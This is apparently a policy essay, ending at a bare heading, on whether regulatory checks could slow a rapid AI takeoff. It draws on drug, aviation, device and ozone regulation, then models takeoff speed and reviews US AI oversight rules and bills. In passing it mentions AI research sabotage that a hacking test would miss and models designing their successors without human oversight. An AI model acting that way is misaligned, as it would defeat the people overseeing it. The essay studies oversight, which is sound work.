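Europe's new law on edited plants shows that competition can help loosen a rule that has stood for two decades. Governments sometimes relax a rule because another country is moving faster. A regulator may also come to depend on fees from the companies it regulates, or let those companies do its checks. And companies can move the work, or smuggle it, to countries where the rule doesn't apply. A check that would in theory double the length of a takeoff would add much less time if any of this happened a few months in.

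### The drug lag

In the early 1970s critics of the FDA began to complain of a "drug lag", as Wardell had found that new drugs reached the United States later than Britain. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* summarises Wardell's surveys of doctors in both countries. British doctors widely prescribed some drugs that Americans could not get, and preferred these drugs to any others for certain conditions. Doctors at a leading American teaching hospital had not heard of many of them, but generally wanted the ones they did know. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. New drugs had done some harm in Britain, but much less than older ones.

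Companies responded by moving research abroad. The fifteen largest American firms, which did about 80 percent of the industry's research, almost never ran the first human test of a new drug abroad before 1966. By 1974 they did so for half of their new drugs. American companies spent 5 percent of their research money abroad in 1961 and 15 percent in 1974. American law also banned the export of drugs the FDA had not approved, so a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe while it waited for approval needed a factory there. Tariffs and taxes were drawing drug factories abroad before 1962, so regulation isn't the whole explanation. But Grabowski notes that among American multinationals, only drug companies regularly launched new products abroad first.

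For twenty years all this had surprisingly little effect on the main rule, that companies must prove a drug works. Congress kept that rule when it relaxed the export ban in 1986. Companies could run early trials in Britain, but they still had to satisfy the FDA before they could sell in the world's largest drug market. Britain moved towards the American system with a stricter law in 1971, just as American companies were shifting research abroad.

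American officials now make a similar argument about China. According to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), phase 1 trials that may take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China. This compares the upper end of the American range with a single Chinese figure, so it probably exaggerates the gap. In *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*, Gardner (2026) reports that human trials in China can begin within 18 months of a molecule's discovery. He mentions heavy government investment as well as the regulatory environment.

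Fear of China has so far led the FDA only to give drugmakers clearer instructions and more help with applications, without changing the requirement to prove efficacy. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) describes a programme that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner. The FDA believes that companies send it more data than a first trial requires because its instructions are unclear and they fear it will halt the trial. It also blames delays on ethics reviews, contracts and slow recruitment, which would hold up trials even if the agency answered every application immediately.

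Politicians and companies make the same case against safety rules for AI. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. But much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation, and the record of drugs after 1962 suggests the opposite.

### AIDS and the user-fee law

Pressure from patients did more to change the approval rules than the drug-lag argument had. Between 1980 and 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review a new drug, and Olson (2002) describes increasing complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies. In October 1988 activists besieged the FDA's headquarters, and later that month the agency issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening illnesses. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies would pay the FDA to hire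 more reviewers. In return, the agency would aim to decide on 90 percent of applications within six months for drugs that offered a major advance and within twelve months, later ten, for the rest.

Patients and companies wanted the same law for different reasons. Someone dying of AIDS wanted a drug quickly and had no reason to care whether an American or a British company sold it. Companies wanted to start earning sooner from all their drugs, minor or major. The timing suggests that patients got the law passed, since critics had already been complaining about the drug lag for almost twenty years. The shorter deadline for important drugs also looks like a response to patients, as does accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced the same year. But AIDS can't explain why ordinary drugs got deadlines too.

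Reviews became much faster. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Over the same period, the FDA used the fees to increase its reviewing staff by about 77 percent. But the median for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose again after 1998, from about 13 months to 20. PharmaTimes, comparing longer periods before and after the law, reports that the average fell from 34 months to 16.

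It is less clear how much the fees themselves contributed. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) describes a study by Michigan and Harvard researchers that found the fee programme had not affected approval times. The fees may have helped only by paying for more reviewers, who would have worked just as fast if public money had paid them.

Faster reviews also did little to shorten the total time a drug takes, most of which goes into trials. According to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, the time from permission for human trials to final approval stayed at about eight years from 1983 to 2017, so the trials must have grown longer by roughly as much as the review got shorter. The slowdown factor for the whole process therefore changed little, despite two decades of pressure and a great deal of money.

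The evidence behind each approval has changed more. In 1995–97, 81 percent of newly approved drugs had at least two main trials, but by 2015–17 only 53 percent did. Jonathan Darrow, the study's lead author, sees "a gradual erosion of the evidence" that the FDA requires, according to Advisory Board (2020). The median number of patients studied stayed at around 800, but even a large trial can give a misleading result that a second trial might have exposed.

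The FDA now depends heavily on fees from drug companies. Advisory Board reports that these fees rose from nearly $30 million in 1993 to $908 million in 2018, when they covered 80 percent of the salaries for drug reviews. Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, and the current authority expires in September 2027, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its targets with the industry. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that the FDA released its proposed goals for 2028 to 2032 in August, and BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association, describes itself as a lead negotiator of the agreement. The application fee gives the agency a strong reason to decide on time but no direct reason to approve a drug, because the company pays it whatever the FDA decides.

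### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, looked for signs of rushed decisions among 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the 1992 law, approvals clustered just before the deadline. An important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Drugs submitted before the law showed no such peak. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in their approvals moved too, which is good evidence that the deadlines caused the peaks.

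Once on sale, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers cut short the final stage, in which they settle the label's wording and plan how to manage the risks.

These results rest on a small number of drugs. Carpenter published an earlier version in 2008 and had to correct it after the FDA found mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the drugs near a deadline had done as well as the rest,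 about four would have had problems, so the effect amounts to about nine drugs in twelve years. Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five warnings and said the FDA had missed many itself.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study with corrected data and more control variables, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in that answer, but the data still needed correcting. Drugs decided just before the deadline may also have been harder cases from the start. Even if the effect is real, industry fees may not be the cause. Cohen, Gurun and Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern in many countries around the ends of months and years, which were not legal deadlines.

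Faster review may carry some risk. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, linked it to more serious adverse reactions among drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, after adjusting for how widely doctors used the drugs. The evidence from withdrawals is less consistent. GAO found that companies had withdrawn 1.56 percent of the drugs approved in 1993–96 for safety reasons, and 5.34 percent of those approved in 1997–2000. But the rate rose only from 3.10 percent in the eight years before the law to 3.47 percent in the eight years after it, or one extra withdrawal for every 270 drugs. The FDA objected that this was not a real increase, and there were too few withdrawals to show that the FDA was wrong.

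Patients probably still gained on balance. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that earlier access gained patients the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years were lost. The loss estimate covers only drugs that companies later withdrew, not harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. That harm would have to be more than twice the upper limit for withdrawn drugs to cancel even the lowest estimate of the benefit.

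### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can also hand part of their work to the companies they regulate. A company cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work for it. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider could, but the manufacturer pays them and their bosses want the plane finished.

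In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned about 15 percent less fuel. The following July American Airlines, long loyal to Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. This was quicker, partly because a modified aircraft needs less certification than a new one.

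The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input, based on a single sensor. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training, and it would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they did. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, unaware of how powerful Boeing had made it. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

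The US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and the FAA had supervised Boeing far too weakly. It also found that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to put schedule and costs ahead of safety. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. An international panel of aviation regulators found that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Competition and delegation do not always lead to such failures. Airbus faced the same competition, and European regulators also let it approve parts of its own work, but the A320neo had no comparable failure.

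The rules became stricter after the crashes. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more say over which of their employees may act for it, and introduced fines for managers who interfere with those employees. The same law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern cockpit alerts after December 2022. But Boeing had not finished two further versions of the plane by then, and had warned that it might cancel one of them. Congress exempted both, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

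### Europe's law on medical devices

Manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which turned out in 2010 to be filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Partly because of this scandal, the EU adopted a much stricter law in 2017. It required more clinical evidence, surprise factory inspections and closer supervision of the certifiers. Devices already on sale needed new certificates too.

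The EU has twice postponed parts of its Medical Device Regulation, but mainly for reasons other than foreign competition. The law was due to apply from May 2020, and the EU delayed it for a year because of the pandemic. The second delay was mainly due to a shortage of certifiers. By October 2022 they had received about 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, and governments feared that hospitals would run short of devices. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the law, for example by dropping the five-year limit on certificates, and named the industry's competitiveness as one of its aims.

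### Britain's ban on exporting machines

From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted exports of industrial machinery to keep the technology from leaving the country, and for much of that time it also banned skilled workers from emigrating. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), drawing on a study by the historian David Jeremy, calls the policy largely ineffective because people frequently smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to the United States in 1789 and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the emigration ban in 1824 and the restrictions on machinery exports in 1843.

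Smuggling shows that people evaded the ban, but the ban may still have caused delay. Other countries took decades to catch up with Britain, for many reasons, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have caught up if they could have ordered the machines legally. The ban was also meant to protect British manufacturers, not public safety, so foreigners had no reason to respect it.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the case to argue that governments would struggle to hold back a technology that could multiply economic output. They expect control of AI to look less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. But they are asking whether rules could hold for several decades. They accept that limits on the largest AI training runs should be enforceable for some time, because such runs need so much computing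 power. A rule that only had to last through a takeoff of a few years would be easier to maintain than Britain's ban was.

### Rules that held

Despite competition, governments tightened drug laws after thalidomide, device laws after the Dalkon Shield and aviation law after the 737 MAX crashes. Some restraints have lasted even though breaking them would have brought an advantage. Most researchers in the insulin race followed the NIH's guidelines, and Europe kept its rules on engineered crops while farmers elsewhere planted them.

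The phase-out of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is a larger example. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit and later to end production of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Smugglers ran a black market in CFCs in the 1990s. Emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, began to rise again after 2012, and scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China without access to any factory. They reported the rise in 2018, and within about a year emissions had dropped sharply. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. The big chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so they lost less by complying than they had feared.

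### Conditions under which rules last

Most of the rules that lasted were hard for companies to escape by moving, and outsiders could check whether they complied. The table gives a rough judgement on both points.

| Rule | Could people escape it by moving? | Could outsiders check compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works | Not if they wanted American sales | Yes, FDA staff review the trial data | In force since 1962, with faster reviews and fewer trials per drug |
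| Certification of the 737 MAX | No | Only partly, since Boeing staff did much of the checking | Failed, then became stricter |
| EU device law of 2017 | Not if they wanted European sales | Yes, but too slowly | Partly postponed twice |
| Phase-out of CFCs | Rarely, because of the trade limits | Yes, from air samples | Held, with some cheating |
| British ban on exporting machinery | Yes | Hardly | Evaded, then repealed |

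A country can enforce its rules better by controlling who sells in its market than by controlling who leaves its borders. A drug company that moved its trials to Britain still needed FDA approval to sell in the United States, but Britain could not stop Slater once he had landed in America. Controlling the market only works if the market is too valuable to give up and the danger comes from selling the product. The second condition did not hold for Britain, which could not have protected its lead in textiles by refusing to buy American cloth.

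Independent checking requires enough staff as well as legal powers. The FAA had the authority to examine MCAS closely but lacked the information and the people to do it. Europe's certifiers also had the authority, but a backlog of applications forced the EU to postpone its deadlines. The FDA hired more reviewers, which let it speed up its reviews without abandoning the trials.

Pressure to relax a rule also depends on who is harmed by waiting. It grows fastest when those people can name what the rule is keeping from them and have no substitute. AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and had nothing else to take, so they organised. The people who might have benefited from the drugs Peltzman thought were missing never knew what they had lost. Europe's livestock farmers could import engineered feed, so they could tolerate a ban on growing it.

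Most of the strict rules also followed a disaster that the public could trace to a product, and memories of the disaster helped protect the rules. The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA did not follow such a disaster, and they were among the quickest to loosen.

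## How fast a takeoff could be and what a check would add

A safety rule that ten years of lobbying would defeat could still be useful if the takeoff lasts only two years. Forecasters disagree about how long a takeoff would last. A few consider days or weeks plausible, while others doubt that AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress for long. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which many years of progress happen in months, and notes that significant disagreement remains.

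### The feedback loop

AI progresses mainly because companies use more computing power and researchers improve the software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the ways people use a finished model. Once AI systems do the research, better software means more and better researchers, who improve the software again.

Two things slow this loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. They also get in one another's way, so a thousand researchers working at once achieve much less than a thousand times what one would. Whether the growing AI workforce can outpace these effects depends on the returns to research, r, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below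 1, each doubling takes longer and the loop dies out.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the loop as three equations:

Ṡ = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the quality of the software and Ṡ is how fast it improves. R is the research input, which combines labour L with the computing power C that researchers need for experiments. A λ below 1 represents crowding among researchers, β represents the rising difficulty of new improvements, and α represents the importance of labour relative to experiments. The other letters are constants. In the third equation, the amount of AI labour depends on the quality of the software, so improvements in software feed back into research.

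If C stays fixed, the growth rate Ṡ/S is proportional to S^(λα − β), so growth speeds up if r, the ratio λα/β, is greater than 1. If λα is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With λα still at 0.6 but β at 0.8, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimates

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that computing power then stays constant and that nobody stops to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. The results therefore describe a takeoff before any delay from safety checks.

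The model has three main inputs. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research, estimated at 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–24, with a median of 8. The second is r, estimated at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how much better software can get before it reaches a physical or mathematical limit, estimated at 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements in efficiency. As software approaches the limit, r falls to zero.

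They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60 percent of the runs, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates took place within one year, and in about 20 percent more than ten years did. For four months, the shares were about 40 and 10 percent. They attribute only half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress in their model requires six years of software progress. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a new paradigm.

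Davidson and Houlden admit that their inputs are largely guesses. They took the initial speed-up partly from surveys of AI researchers, and they call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty. They estimated r from how fast software improved as companies put more effort into it, then adjusted the estimate by judgement. Their 60 percent chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump follows almost directly from the range they chose for r. If both ends of that range were a quarter lower, the chance would be about 45 percent.

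The equations also make the debatable assumption that a company can make up for scarce computing power for experiments with more thinking, at a constant rate of exchange. If researchers can't do without large experiments, more AI labour will soon stop helping, however clever it is. Other simplifications make the estimated speed too low, since companies would probably keep buying chips during a takeoff. The results are best read as showing that a takeoff of a year or two is plausible, and are much weaker evidence about how likely it is.

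Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which companies have to train each new model from scratch. Training delays each model, as a required check would, but companies use part of their software improvements to shorten the training runs, and progress is still fast. They could not shorten a check whose length is set by law in the same way.

### Evidence that research is already speeding up

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean they do eight times as much research. METR (2026) gives two possible explanations for the figure. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending most of the time saved on other work that has become the bottleneck. Or AI may have sped up coding much less, and researchers may now produce far more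 code because extra code is so valuable.

In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that the tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR sees tentative reasons to think that even these figures are too high.

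The best evidence on the pace of research as a whole is still METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and analysed internal data. The main measure METR made public was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

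The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the recent improvement look too steep. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

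*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out more computing power as the explanation for the acceleration, and found nothing that would soon stop the trend, such as a shortage of chips or data. METR also understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The present speed-up therefore comes from people working with AI, which is an earlier stage than the one where Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins.

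Outsiders could easily have missed the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models' scores alone could pass for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Only the unreleased models make that interpretation hard to sustain. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected progress to speed up by a factor of just 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

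If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Growth in computing power supplies part of the progress and has not sped up, so software has to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. Software progress also depends on experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration, Cotra puts the increase in labour at four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

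The survey figures imply a smaller speed-up than Anthropic measured. If AI had only doubled the value of researchers' work, software progress would be 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule. With half of all progress coming from software, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers may gain more from AI than the technical workers METR surveyed, since they use stronger internal models. If they don't, the company's measured speed-up has other causes, or the square-root rule is wrong.

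Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. A single doubling can't show whether it will compound, because progress that sped up once and then held steady could look the same over one year as progress that was about to speed up again. Only the second implies an r above 1.

Anthropic has nevertheless concluded that it has met a threshold its safety policy sets for accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy requires twice the usual amount of progress in a year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The company may count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A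 day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

The filing is weak evidence about speed, because it doesn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects. It is better evidence that a company can notice an acceleration too late. By November, Anthropic was acknowledging that it had identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with its models of 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

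Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became possible. 杨 (2026) adds that the company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control, in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Such oversight would take time in every generation, and Davidson and Houlden's scenario doesn't include it.

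### A takeoff in eight generations

A simple example shows how much different kinds of check would matter in a takeoff that keeps speeding up. Suppose the takeoff runs through eight generations of models. The first takes six months to build its successor, and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The eight gaps are 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 months, which add up to about 19 months. The last twelve months contain as much progress as 3.4 years at the starting pace. That is a little faster than three years of progress in one year, a mark that Davidson and Houlden's model passes in about 60 percent of runs.

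Suppose that each model must pass a three-month development check before it may work on its successor, and that no useful work happens during the check. Eight checks add 24 months, so the takeoff lasts about 43 months, a slowdown factor of 2.3. The first gap grows by half, from six months to nine, while the last grows about sevenfold, from half a month to three and a half.

A fixed check also means that every generation takes at least three months, even if AI systems could do the research in an afternoon. Without the check, the gaps in this example could never add up to more than 20 months, however many generations followed the eighth.

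If safety work instead adds 25 percent to the time each generation takes, the takeoff lasts about 24 months, and the last gap between generations is still only about 19 days. If safety work takes 25 percent of the resources, and progress depends on the rest, the takeoff lasts 25 months.

AI might also speed up the checks. If the first check takes three months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, research and checks together take about 28 months. Each check then takes half as long as the research, so the delay is proportional to the research time.

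If a three-month check applies only to release, the takeoff inside the company still takes 19 months, but the public gets every model three months late. That delay is half a generation at the start, but by the end it puts the newest model on sale four generations behind the newest one in the company's data centre.

| Rule | Length of takeoff | Slowdown factor | Last gap | Progress in the final year, at the starting pace |
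|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | 1.0 | 0.5 months | 3.4 years |
| Three-month development check | 43 months | 2.3 | 3.5 months | 1.6 years |
| Cost that adds 25% to the time | 24 months | 1.25 | 0.6 months | 3.1 years |
| Development check that shortens with the research | 28 months | 1.5 | 0.7 months | 2.9 years |
| Three-month release check | 19 months | 1.0 | 0.5 months | 3.4 years |

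The timing of the extra months also matters if Cotton-Barratt is right that alignment is hardest somewhat beyond human level. Without a rule, the last four generations in the example take less than four months in total. The fixed check gives people another twelve months during that stretch, while making each generation take 25 percent longer gives them less than one.

### What the result depends on

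The 43-month figure assumes that research stops during each check. A company would probably keep working with its last approved model, though more slowly. If it does, and regulators examine one model at a time, the takeoff takes about 31 months. In the first three generations, the company makes up much of the lost time. From the fourth generation on, the older model finishes the next system before the check on the current one ends, so the length of the check alone determines the pace. A rule that allowed work to continue would therefore add little delay early on and still prevent the fastest part of the takeoff.

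Companies could also avoid checks by using fewer generations of models for the research, but each approved model would then have to do several steps, more slowly than its successors would have done them. If a model needs the same time for every step, the quickest plan in the example uses three checks. The company does two steps with the first model, two with the next one it submits and four with the last. It finishes in about 33 months, ten months sooner than if every generation were checked, but the second half of the takeoff then depends on a single check. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a new check after a set amount of progress instead of for each new model, if they can measure progress.

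*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) drew on METR's tests of public models and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Examiners may therefore need more time to check later models, while the research takes less. AI can write tests and read millions of transcripts, but some parts of a check can't go faster, such as watching how a model behaves over weeks of real use. If AI speeds up only half of each check, the takeoff in the example lasts about 36 months, not 28. Examiners would also have to trust the AI systems that helped them, and the most capable of these might be closely related to the model being checked.

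The slowdown factor depends even more on how fast the research would go without checks, since the eight checks add 24 months in every case. If each step still took six months, the takeoff would last 48 months without checks and 72 with them, a factor of 1.5. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, full automation makes software progress eight times as fast. Overall progress is then about four times as fast, so each step takes six weeks instead of six months. The eight steps would then take 12 months without checks and 36 with them, a factor of 3.

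The ratio of 0.7 is fairly fast if the feedback loop alone has to produce it. If each step improves the software about threefold, roughly as much as half a year of recent AI progress, and λα is 0.6, as in the earlier illustration, r would have to be about 2. That is well within Davidson and Houlden's range, but they put the chance of a value at least that high at only about one in four. The gaps could also shrink because AI takes over more of the work from people, which has probably been the main effect so far.

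A shorter check of one month, which is about what developers and evaluators are used to, would bring the total to 27 months, a slowdown by a factor of 1.4. The example also assumes that every model passes. One failure late in the takeoff would add at least another three months, nearly as long as the last four generations would take without any rule, plus the time needed to fix the problem.

Growth in computing power would offset some of the delay. A company can keep buying chips while it waits, and after two extra years it would have many more of them for the research between checks. That could shorten the 19 months of research but not the 24 months of waiting. The takeoff would therefore last at least two years, as long as each of the eight models needs a full three-month check and isn't allowed to do research until it passes.

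## Checks proposed for advanced AI and what each would slow

As of December 2026, no American law makes an AI company wait before using a new model to build the next one. Current rules cover what companies publish and when they release a model, so they don't slow research inside the company. Several proposals would slow that research directly. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, and each would slow a different part of a takeoff.

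### State and federal rules in force

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. Under the law, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, design their own safety practices, publish them and report serious incidents. State agencies can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, presents the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for later policies. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

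California's law is binding and requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model, but no agency has to accept the report first. The law also covers models used only inside a company, though lightly. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments. The state might therefore learn that a takeoff had begun, but it could not use this law to make the company wait.

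Some of the politicians behind these laws want much more. In a September 2026 letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers for three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the leading companies to agree immediately on a common framework for it.

The federal government reviews models before release, though participation is officially voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones need attention. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. An earlier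 draft allowed up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of President Trump's advisers thought that was too long, according to CIO Dive.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models without the company's consent, forcing it to withdraw them from the public. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and officials cleared it for broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The organisation is a critic of the administration, but the dates support its main point.

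The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 was cleared 12 days after its limited launch. OpenAI had briefed officials before that launch, so that review took somewhat longer than 12 days in total. Both delays were still short compared with the roughly ten months the FDA spends on a drug application.

Later reviews may be slower. The government finalised its framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers. Stern found that unclear requirements accounted for much of the delay for new medical devices, and AI developers could face similar delays if they don't know what they have to prove.

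The Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with five developers and had run more than 40 evaluations when it signed the latest three agreements, as reported in The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The centre is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

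The executive order does not limit what a company does with a model before release, so the company can use the model for research during the 30 days just before the planned release. If the same 30 days had to pass before each model could do research, the takeoff of eight generations would last about 27 months instead of 19. The test also measures hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but inclined to sabotage research.

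### Bills that would go further

A binding federal permit would need a basis in statute. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one through the executive order, and that the courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule him. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. This power would add no delay until the president used it. It could then stop one company's work for as long as the restriction lasted, provided the law covered internal use.

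Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure wouldn't slow a takeoff, but regulators would need this information to enforce a check on development, such as the waiting period for internal use that annawang proposed in November.

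The executive order may have made stricter rules easier to introduce later. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the same section of the order rules out "an FDA for AI" and sets up a government test for dangerous abilities, which such an agency would need.

### An FDA for AI

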